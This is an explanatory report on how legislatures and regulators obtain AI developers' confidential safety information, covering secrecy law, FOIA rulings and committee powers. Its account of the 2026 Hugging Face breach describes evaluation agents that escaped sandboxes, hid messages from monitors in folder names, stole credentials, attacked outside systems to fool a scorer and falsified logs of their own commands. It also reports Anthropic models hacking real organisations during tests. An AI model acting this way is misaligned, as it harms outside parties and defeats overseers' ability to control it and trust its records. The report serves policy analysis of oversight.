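# How legislatures oversee the confidential safety information of AI developers

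## What AI developers know about their systems and why legislatures need it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, record what goes wrong and decide whether a model is fit for release. Outsiders see some of this work. Much of the rest is confidential safety information, meaning unpublished material held by a developer or a public body that bears on whether an AI system is dangerous. Legislators who want this information usually work through a committee, a group of members with a formal remit to question ministers, public bodies or companies.

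Legislatures want this information because they write the rules, and lawmakers who don't know the technology can miss what they most need to regulate. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which left out foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots). A legislature also has to check whether the government is enforcing existing laws, and company announcements are a poor basis for that. OpenAI itself wrote in September 2026 that decisions about AI's development should rest on evidence that outsiders can examine, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

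### The kinds of safety material

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers usually publish headline scores when they release a model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice for two benchmarks of research and programming skill, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. Developers mostly keep the transcripts behind a score private, including the model's chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes out as it works. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of existing incident reporting, which relies largely on public data and so lacks material that would help explain a failure.

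A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do once a model has them. The framework records the developer's intentions, and the developer can rewrite it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points.

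A system card is a public document that accompanies a new model and summarises its test results and safeguards. Companies usually publish system cards when they release models, so outsiders learn little from them about models kept for internal use. Charnock and colleagues consider this a serious gap because developers use such models to write code, generate training data and carry out safety research, and a faulty model doing this work could damage its successors. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Neither that law nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what developers must disclose about the models themselves. Some developers voluntarily disclose more. Anthropic, for example, published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before releasing it.

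Incident logs record when a model did something harmful or unauthorised, or nearly did. Developers have published this information haphazardly. In September 2026, OpenAI conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often waited until it could bundle several incidents into one report or add them to a system card. Shortly before that, Reuters had reported that OpenAI had known for weeks about agents that made more than 15,000 edits to a coding forum and had not disclosed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI as companies that reported similar incidents months after they happened.

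OpenAI has since adopted a voluntary framework under which any employee can flag an incident. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, as Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* notes, and the company decides what to publish. Outsiders can piece together only a modest record compared with a full log. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, reached 44 entries for agents that acted clearly against their users' intentions.

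Internal warnings and records of release decisions are the hardest material for outsiders to see. A warning may be an automated alert, an engineer's message to a manager or a researcher's memo. A decision record shows who weighed the evidence, what they knew and why they approved a model's release. Developers do not normally publish either, but legislators would need both to learn whether a company understood a danger before the public did.

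### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs an online repository where programmers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents (models that act through tools, such as by running commands on a computer) had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

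OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and staff had switched off some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents could install software packages from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally, and they used it to get out of the sandboxes.

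OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes the sequence of events. In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another notes in Artifactory, which grew into a message board, and by 26 May some had exploited a flaw in the service to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator credentials. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. Staff took it offline, blocked the routes they knew about and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names and had found another way onto the internet.

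On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice anything wrong until 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

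OpenAI published a preliminary notice on 21 July, followed by updates, a conference presentation and a 37-page technical report. In a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it called the episode a "warning shot". The post's most important admission for oversight is that an internal team had seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realize that the board existed or understand what it meant. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that OpenAI had not released the prompt, the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

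Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, conducted the outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days on terms agreed with the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also corrected OpenAI's first notice, which said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the answer to any task, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's August post gives much the same explanation. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own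 commands, though only on a small scale.

The correction matters because stealing answers spoils one test, while agents that set out to deceive the scorer and alter logs could undermine the evidence a company or a committee would use to judge whether a model is safe.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists matters outside its scope, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own inquiry. The public therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June. This is one reason Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the company in September to ask for logs and internal communications, as MeriTalk reported.

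### The chain of delegation

In a representative democracy, voters elect a legislature. The legislature passes laws and leaves their execution to a government and, in many fields, to a regulator, a public body with legal power over the firms it supervises. Voters can know whether this authority is being used well only if information passes from the firms back through these institutions to them, and it can stop at every stage.

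Safety information can also fail to reach a company's own leaders, in which case regulators cannot get it from them. At OpenAI, information from the team that saw the message board in May did not reach the leaders who dealt with the outage in July.

How much a regulator learns from a developer depends heavily on the wording of the law. Under SB 53, a developer must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. But the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, KQED reported, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. The best-known loss of control over AI agents to date thus fell outside the first American state law on frontier AI. KQED concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often the same thing had happened at companies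 that chose not to mention it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state's attorney general alleges that the company publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told state investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The incidents in the larger count were not necessarily successful attacks, the two counts may use different definitions, and no court has tested the allegations. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. If the counts are accurate and comparable, a legislator who relied on public disclosures would have known of about a third of the incidents.

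How information passes from the executive branch to the legislature gets less attention. Under SB 53, a developer reports an incident to an emergency office rather than to the public, and a legislator may hear of it only if the office passes it on or a committee knows to ask. Proposals for better reporting often stop at the executive branch too. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers share details of training runs only with government, and share risk assessments, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts. The government recipients they name are executive offices and agencies, with no legislative committees.

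Finally, legislators who read a document on condition that they never repeat it can act on what they learn, but they cannot explain to voters why they acted. Voters then have to trust that the oversight is sound.

The three kinds of public body in this chain (testing institutes, regulators and legislative committees) have different powers. Kolt and colleagues write that a government recipient of safety information needs the capacity to keep it secure, the technical competence to understand it, the legal authority and resources to respond, and independence. A testing institute has the competence but not the authority. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that developers choose to provide, and it can see a lot when they consent. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, non-public versions of the filters that guard their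 models, and that the government testers found ways around the filters, which the companies then used to strengthen their safeguards. AISI had no power to demand this access. A regulator can demand access within whatever limits the law sets. A legislative committee neither tests models nor supervises firms day to day, but it can question the minister, the regulator and the firm, and its members can propose changes to the law that governs them all.

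### Three questions that distinguish oversight designs

Arrangements for giving legislators access to safety material differ in many particulars, but most of the variation comes down to three questions.

Forms of legislative scrutiny differ partly in who may see the material. In secret-cleared scrutiny, selected legislators may see classified or equally restricted documents but may not disclose their contents. A closed session is a private meeting or reading arrangement that gives confidential access without security clearance. Public scrutiny uses open hearings and published letters and documents that anyone can read.

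Oversight also varies in what triggers it. Political scientists call it "police patrol" oversight when it routinely inspects a sample of activity, whether or not anyone has complained. "Fire alarm" oversight begins when an employee, a victim, a reporter or the firm itself signals a problem.

Oversight also differs in whether firms supply information voluntarily or under compulsion. Cooperative scrutiny depends on a firm's willingness to hand over information it could lawfully withhold. Compulsion is a legal demand for documents or testimony, backed by a penalty for refusal.

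Oversight can be secret or public, routine or prompted by an alarm, and compelled or cooperative, and these choices are independent. Suppose a committee wants to read the incident log of an invented developer, Larkfield. The committee might send three security-cleared members to inspect the log every March, under a law that fines Larkfield if it refuses. That oversight would be secret, routine and compelled. Or an engineer might tell a newspaper that the log records an escape from a sandbox, and the committee might then invite Larkfield's chief executive to a televised hearing, which she attends voluntarily with a redacted copy. That oversight would be public, prompted by an alarm and cooperative. After the same newspaper story, the committee could instead order Larkfield to produce the whole log and read it in private. Larkfield could also agree to publish the log every quarter, without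 a scandal or a legal order.

A legislature could choose any of twelve ways to scrutinize the same log, because there are three possible audiences, two triggers and two footings. The yield of that scrutiny is the amount of relevant, accurate and previously unknown information it produces. If the chief executive's redacted copy shows only the entry that the newspaper had already printed, her hearing yields almost nothing, even if many people watched it.

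## What counts as confidential safety information, and from whom it may be withheld

Larkfield's chief executive attended her hearing voluntarily, so she could black out any part of the log. A private company needs a legal ground for secrecy only when a law or binding order would otherwise require disclosure. Freedom of information laws, by contrast, require a government agency to release a record on request unless an exemption applies. The grounds for secrecy therefore matter most once a developer has given a document to a government or a law requires the developer to publish it.

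### The grounds for secrecy

American courts define a trade secret fairly narrowly in freedom of information cases. According to *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview written for Congress (Barczewski, 2024), the term covers a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a firm uses to make its products and that took innovation or substantial effort to create. This definition would probably cover a new training method but not a count of sandbox escapes.

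However, the same exemption in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) protects "confidential" commercial information, a much wider category. Until 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the test, an agency that wanted to withhold information it had compelled a firm to supply generally had to show that releasing it would harm the firm's competitive position or make such information harder to obtain in future. Commercial information now qualifies if its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Incident logs that a developer has never published already meet the first condition.

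Some details would help an attacker or a weapon-maker, such as a working exploit, a prompt that gets past a model's safety filter, or the laboratory steps a model supplied during a biological-weapons test. Trade secrecy and security are often both reasons to withhold the same page, but a company that publishes its own trade secret bears the loss itself, while a published exploit endangers everyone who runs the vulnerable software.

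The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it must publish where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The government decides what is classified, so Larkfield cannot classify a memo by marking it "secret". To withhold a classified record under FOIA, an agency must show that officials followed the proper procedure in classifying it and that its content falls within the executive order on classification.

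Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, but not the facts they discuss. Pending litigation is a separate, weaker ground for withholding information. It can justify delaying disclosure that would damage a trial or an investigation, but a lawsuit does not make an old incident log privileged, because engineers wrote the log to do their jobs, not to obtain legal advice.

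Personal data includes the names of staff who raised concerns and users' conversations that appear in transcripts. Redaction is usually enough to protect it.

Embarrassment is not a legal ground for withholding information. It is neither on California's list nor among FOIA's nine exemptions. If a document that embarrasses a company also contains a trade secret, only the trade secret justifies withholding it.

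Five documents from Larkfield's files show how the grounds apply.

| Document | Ground for secrecy | What the ground does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a biological-weapons test | Security; also classification, if the government has classified the result | That the model crossed a danger threshold, and what managers did next |
| Log of an agent's escape from a sandbox | Security, until engineers fix the flaw | The dates, the alerts and who received them |
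| Memo warning of rushed testing | Usually none, apart from staff names | The warning and the managers' reply |
| Description of a new training method | Trade secret | That the new method made the model less safe |
| Lawyer's advice on reporting the escape | Legal privilege | The escape itself, and whether Larkfield reported it |

Larkfield would like to hide the memo more than any other document, though it has the least right to do so. If it gave the memo to an American agency under a promise of privacy, the agency might well be able to keep it from the public as confidential commercial information, because courts read "commercial" broadly. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed an agency to withhold a record only if the agency foresees a specific harm to an interest that an exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. This requirement may do little to get the memo released, because the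 Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, bars officials from releasing many kinds of commercial information.

### What American agencies may withhold from Congress

An agency that may withhold a record from the public may still have to give it to lawmakers. FOIA states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The Senate report on the original act explained that the law concerns the public's right to know, and that Congress is the public's collective representative. An agency can still invoke another source of law, such as executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain internal communications private. Some confidentiality statutes also make an exception for Congress. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022), a law firm briefing, describes a rule that protects information companies give an agency but expressly permits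 disclosure to either house or to any committee or subcommittee.

The main court rulings on trade secrets came from disputes over oil companies' data. *Ashland Oil, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1976), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), concerned a company's estimates of its natural gas reserves on federal land, which everyone agreed were a valuable trade secret. On 6 October 1975, Representative John Moss, writing as a member of Congress, asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, for the data. The FTC treated his letter as an ordinary FOIA request and refused. On 29 October he asked again as chairman of a House oversight subcommittee, and the FTC agreed. Ashland sued, arguing that Congress would inevitably make the figures public. The court found no substantial evidence that it would, and held that the FTC could hand over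 trade secrets in response to a formal congressional request, even without a subpoena.

In *Exxon Corporation v. Federal Trade Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1978), three companies asked for ten days' notice before the FTC gave a Senate subcommittee data on their uranium holdings, and for an assurance that the data would stay confidential unless a majority of the committee voted to publish it. The judges refused both requests because a compulsory delay could seriously impede congressional investigations and courts should not write Congress's internal rules. They did require a valid formal request from Congress or a committee, and they expected the FTC to tell Congress which material was confidential. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corporation* (1980), the same court held that the FTC may not deny Congress access to confidential documents, including trade secrets, and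 that giving them to Congress does not count as making them public.

Whether an individual member has the same right remains disputed. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* advises agencies that they may lawfully withhold exempt records from a member who is not acting as chair of a committee or subcommittee, but should not lightly refuse a member who needs the records for official work. The D.C. Circuit took a broader view in 1979, reasoning that every member takes part in lawmaking and may need information from the executive. The department regards that passage as non-binding, but Barczewski notes that later decisions in the same circuit appear to follow it. A legislator who requests records about an AI model is therefore in a much stronger position if a committee chair signs the request.

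These rules give access to files held by agencies, not by companies. A committee has a strong claim to see the results of a biological-weapons test if Larkfield has given them to an American testing body, but FOIA does not help the committee if Larkfield has kept them to itself. A company can also negotiate some protection when it gives material to an agency. In the Exxon case, the D.C. Circuit recognised an exception where an agency had obtained information by agreeing to give its owner notice before disclosure.

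The California Legislature gave itself weaker access to safety information under SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may, but need not, send them to the Legislature after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. The same permission covers reports from employees but does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which the office must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

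### European and British practice

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act imposes a duty of confidentiality on the authorities that apply the law. Recital 167, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists the interests at stake, including intellectual property and trade secrets, effective enforcement, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The recital has no exception for the legislature like the American one.

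The European Parliament relies instead on a general agreement with the Commission, the EU's executive, and approved a revised version in March (European Parliament, 2026). The agreement obliges the Commission to send Parliament and its committees timely and detailed information for political oversight, and an annex covers confidential material. In a draft letter, the Council of the European Union (2026), which represents national governments, named the transfer of EU classified information to Parliament as one of several problems with the agreement and reserved the right to go to court. European committees therefore depend on an agreement whose legality another EU institution disputes, without the statute and half a century of case law that American committees can cite.

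British practice leaves ministers much discretion over what to disclose. Google DeepMind had given AISI access to its Gemini 3 model before release, and in January 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the junior minister Narayan (2026) replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested or the access it had received, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where possible.

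That answer is hard to reconcile with the grounds for secrecy. The question required only a yes or no about four companies, not test results or methods. A yes would not have revealed a trade secret or helped an attacker. The government might reasonably refuse to confirm that it is testing an unannounced model, since this could reveal a company's launch plans, but the question concerned access before a public release. Narayan cited two kinds of sensitivity without explaining how either applied. He may have wanted to protect AISI's relations with companies that can withdraw their cooperation, which is understandable but is a different reason from commercial secrecy.

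Members of Parliament had tried to obtain similar information in 2024, after news reports suggested that some developers had not given AISI the early access they had promised at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to list the models AISI had tested before release, summarise the findings, and disclose whether any developer had declined to make changes. The committee also asked for the name of any developer that had refused access and its justification, but none of these requests required the committee to see dangerous test results.

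The government therefore decides what to pass on from the material that developers choose to share, and it has its own reasons to say little. A list of refusals would have embarrassed the companies and also shown that the government's policy of voluntary testing was failing.

### What developers promise to tell governments

Developers' written promises to inform governments are mostly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025 against 65 criteria, one of which covered sharing information with governments and other companies. Anthropic and G42, a company with ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates, each scored 90% on that criterion. Amazon scored 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less.

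Companies scored highly when they specified both what they would share and with whom. Anthropic promised to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, one of the company's graded safety standards. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but described the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI mentioned working with governments but did not specify what it would tell them.

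Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's practice may not match the commitments in its framework. OpenAI scored badly on this criterion, yet it has given British and American government testers non-public versions of its filters. Still, a committee can hold a company to a specific promise, while a phrase such as "may share" commits the company to little. None of the promises that Stelling and colleagues quote on this criterion names a legislature as a recipient.

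Kolt and colleagues would reserve details of a model's development for government, but they concede that these are hard to separate from information about safeguards, because a technique for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model valuable. They also suggest splitting material among government bodies, with cybersecurity reports going to a cybersecurity agency and biological ones to a biosecurity agency. Fewer people would then see sensitive details, but a committee might have to approach several agencies to learn about one model. Under their proposal, other developers would receive risk information only if they contributed their own, a condition that a legislature could not meet.

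### The case for withholding material from legislators

The argument for keeping confidential safety information from legislators has three premises. The first is that disclosure does harm. The second is that committees leak, so giving them a document amounts to disclosing it. The third is that a summary contains what legislators need, so they lose little by not seeing the original. If all three were true, developers and ministers would be right to offer summaries and refuse everything else.

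Disclosing some material would plainly do harm. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous could cost lives, and a rival could copy a training method. But disclosing the memo about rushed testing would damage only Larkfield's reputation, which the law does not treat as harm. Commercial harm also fades with time. The D.C. Circuit remarked in 1980 that technology could quickly turn a trade secret into common knowledge, and AI developers now replace their models within months. Biological hazards last much longer, so a document's age alone is not enough to judge whether it is safe to release.

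Courts have been unreceptive to the claim that committees leak, but this is weak evidence against it, because judges presumed that committees would act responsibly and did not measure how often they leak. In the Exxon case, the D.C. Circuit kept that presumption despite allegations that leaks from some committees were common. It suggested that an injured company could take action against a member or staffer who leaked, and that this threat would deter others. A lawsuit may compensate a company for a lost trade secret, but it cannot undo the release of instructions for a weapon. A committee may also openly decide to publish what it holds, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that courts may not prevent this where publication serves a valid legislative purpose.

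Even so, legislators should be compared with the people who already have the material. Company staff, contractors, outside evaluators and government testers may all have seen a test result before any legislator asks for it, and some of them later change jobs. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised this risk in September. Matt Clifford, who chairs the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would prevent the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of commercially valuable information that ARIA had obtained through its funding and oversight.

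The letter describes a route by which one company's secrets could reach a competitor without passing through a committee, though it does not allege that anyone leaked anything. If the government can manage that risk with recusals and access rules, it needs to explain why similar rules would not work for legislators. The danger of leaks is a good reason to control how members read a document, for instance in a supervised reading room, and to limit how many see the most hazardous details, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse them the document.

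The weakest premise is that a summary is enough. Whoever writes the summary chooses what goes into it, and readers cannot ask about material they don't know exists. The D.C. Circuit made a similar point in 1978, when it reasoned that the FTC would always know its own files better than Congress did and might hold relevant data that Congress had never heard of. The court therefore declined to stop the FTC from telling legislators what kinds of material were available.

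The Hugging Face breach shows that a summary can also be wrong. A legislator who had only OpenAI's first notice, which outside investigators later corrected, would have misunderstood why the agents attacked, even if OpenAI wrote it in good faith. It would help if an outside evaluator wrote the summary, but Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and all scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

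A summary is enough for some purposes. A committee drafting a general duty to report incidents may need only their number, causes and severity. But to determine whether Larkfield's managers ignored a warning, a committee needs the warning itself, with its date and the reply. Larkfield could remove the exploit code and the engineer's name before handing over the warning, because the committee does not need them.

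## Asking, summoning and compelling developers to hand over material

A legislator who wants to read Larkfield's memo about rushed testing can ask the company for it in a letter. Her committee can invite the chief executive to discuss the memo. Larkfield can legally ignore both the letter and the invitation. The committee can also order the company to produce the memo and, if the company disobeys, ask the whole chamber to act. A legislator in the minority party can usually only send a letter.

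### From a letter to a contempt proceeding

A committee can order someone to give testimony, hand over papers or do both. British and Australian committees call this order a summons, and American committees call it a subpoena. Contempt is the offence of obstructing the legislature, and a contempt proceeding determines whether someone who defied an order has committed it.

| Instrument | Who can issue it | What refusal costs | Reach over a foreign company |
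|---|---|---|---|
| Members' letter | Any legislator | Bad publicity | None; the company may answer if it likes |
| Invitation | A committee | Bad publicity, and perhaps an order | None; the company may attend if it likes |
| Summons (UK, Australia) | A committee with power to call for people and papers | A possible contempt proceeding | Staff and offices inside the country |
| Subpoena (US) | A committee or subcommittee, by a vote or through its chair | A possible contempt proceeding or court order | Staff and offices inside the country |
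| Contempt proceeding | The whole chamber, on a committee's report | Jail or a fine in the US and Australia; a reprimand in recent British practice | Little, if the person stays abroad |

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they are foreign companies to every legislature outside the United States. If a committee in London summoned the head of OpenAI's office there, he could reply that the incident logs are in California and that he has no authority to release them. Google DeepMind would find it harder to give that answer because its headquarters are in London, although its parent company is American.

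Congress has the strongest powers of the three legislatures. Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime that carries one to twelve months in jail, but the full House or Senate must first vote to refer the case to the Justice Department, which answers to the president and decides whether to prosecute. The department prosecuted Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to Donald Trump, for defying subpoenas from the House committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Each served four months in prison in 2024.

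If a company defies a legislature's subpoena, a court can order it to comply. In October 2015 a US Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site, for records of how it screened adverts for sex trafficking. The site's chief executive refused. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered compliance that August. Using the records, the subcommittee reported in January 2017 that Backpage had removed words suggesting that adverts were for sex with children and then published the adverts. The process took 15 months from subpoena to report, and in that time a frontier AI developer would probably have replaced the model under investigation.

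In Congress, the majority party controls subpoenas. In June 2025, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee tried to compel testimony from Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer and had overseen the government's adoption of AI. Republicans blocked the motion, the second such attempt, according to Axios' *GOP blocks Democrats' latest effort to subpoena Musk* (2025). A company that expects the majority to protect it therefore faces little risk in ignoring a letter from a minority member.

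In principle, the House of Commons has similar powers. Its select committees, most of which oversee government departments, may send for "persons, papers and records", and the House may punish anyone who refuses. But the House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, refused to appear before the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee in 2018. The House admonished him for contempt in April 2019, but he still became the prime minister's chief adviser that July. In 2022 the Commons Privileges Committee proposed making refusal a criminal offence tried by the courts, but Parliament had not done so by 2025.

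British committees therefore depend on invitations. In early 2025, Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint session of two Commons committees on AI and copyright because a government consultation on the subject was still open. That was a weak excuse, since they could have described their position to Parliament during the consultation. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, responded by sending four written questions to be answered by 2 April and asking both companies to attend any future public session, according to Screen Daily.

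A select committee also cannot order a minister's department to hand over papers. Only the whole House can do that, by a vote that the government can normally win. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so this rule applies to whatever AISI has learned from developers.

Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 allows either house of the federal parliament to jail someone for up to six months for contempt, or to fine an individual up to A$5,000 and a company up to A$25,000. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, and the jail term threatens only people Australia can detain. Under the Senate's rules, a committee should invite a witness unless it decides that the circumstances warrant a summons. In April 2024 the chair of a Senate inquiry into supermarket prices warned the head of the grocery chain Woolworths that he could go to jail for not answering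 a question about profitability, but the Senate did not punish him. The federal parliament has jailed people for contempt only once, in 1955.

A body with less formal power sometimes gets further because it is willing to use the power it has. In August, City & State's *Where are the subpoenas Julie Menin touted?* (2026) pointed out that Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, had talked about subpoenas for eight months without issuing one. On 5 October 2026, senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified to the council under oath. Menin said that the first three had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Musk's company, SpaceXAI, did not attend.

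The council subpoenaed SpaceXAI and held a second hearing about the company the following week. The New York City Council's *Press Releases* describe this as its first recorded subpoena against a private actor and say it came after the missed hearing. Ya Libnan instead reports that SpaceXAI ignored a subpoena the council had already issued. Either way, the threat got three reluctant companies to attend, but the hearing drew little information from them or Meta. Menin complained that none of the four witnesses could quantify the risk of a catastrophe. That question may have no good answer, but she was also dissatisfied with their answers about legal liability for deaths and financial losses, which companies can discuss without a forecast.

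### Greg Casar's letters

Congress's first written inquiry into the Hugging Face breach came on 3 August from Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat. They asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got past its safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). A briefing lets members ask follow-up questions, but it doesn't give the public a written answer to check.

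A week later, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published a letter to OpenAI signed by 29 members (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). It contained 23 questions and a request that the company make its logs of the breach public, with a deadline of 24 August. His office released a letter to Anthropic the same day, with 22 signatures and 17 questions (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic had revealed on 30 July that three of its models had reached the internet during security tests and hacked three real organisations. The company had misunderstood its testing contractor, Irregular, and the test environment had stayed connected.

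Many of the questions were specific enough to make a vague reply obvious. Casar asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. He asked who had classified the models under OpenAI's safety framework, at what level and on what date. In question 6, he asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of such an incident. Anthropic had blamed operational failures, citing the models' written statements that they believed the internet access was simulated. Casar asked the company whether it had tested that explanation by any means other than reading what the models wrote.

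None of this obliged the companies to reply. Casar sits on the House Oversight Committee, but his party was in the minority and he wrote as an individual member. In a third letter, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) urged the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. A committee with subpoena power could also call the executives itself, although The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* reported that only Johnson could make this happen. Republicans controlled both the speakership and the committees.

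Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline and OpenAI a week late, on 31 August. Casar judged both replies insufficient. According to his complaints, Anthropic wrote that it had begun reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first notice, and had reviewed 141,006 runs. It said its Mythos 5 model had correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if the environment were real, but had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. It also described follow-up experiments to test what the models had believed. This is substantial information for a company to volunteer, and some of it reflects badly on Anthropic. The company had separately committed to an independent review by METR.

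On 2 September, Casar (2026) replied that Anthropic had failed to answer most of his questions fully. The company had not told him how often its models had acted outside their containers in the past year, what period the 141,006 runs covered, or whether anyone had warned it. It gave little detail about the results of its experiments. It also assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incidents, but Casar wrote that no outsider could evaluate that claim without the logs.

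OpenAI relied more on what it had already published, so its reply added little by the definition of yield used here. It referred Casar to a conference presentation, its blog post of 26 August, the METR and Redwood investigation, and technical reports from Hugging Face and JFrog, the maker of Artifactory. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", but The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that the company had already described this work publicly.

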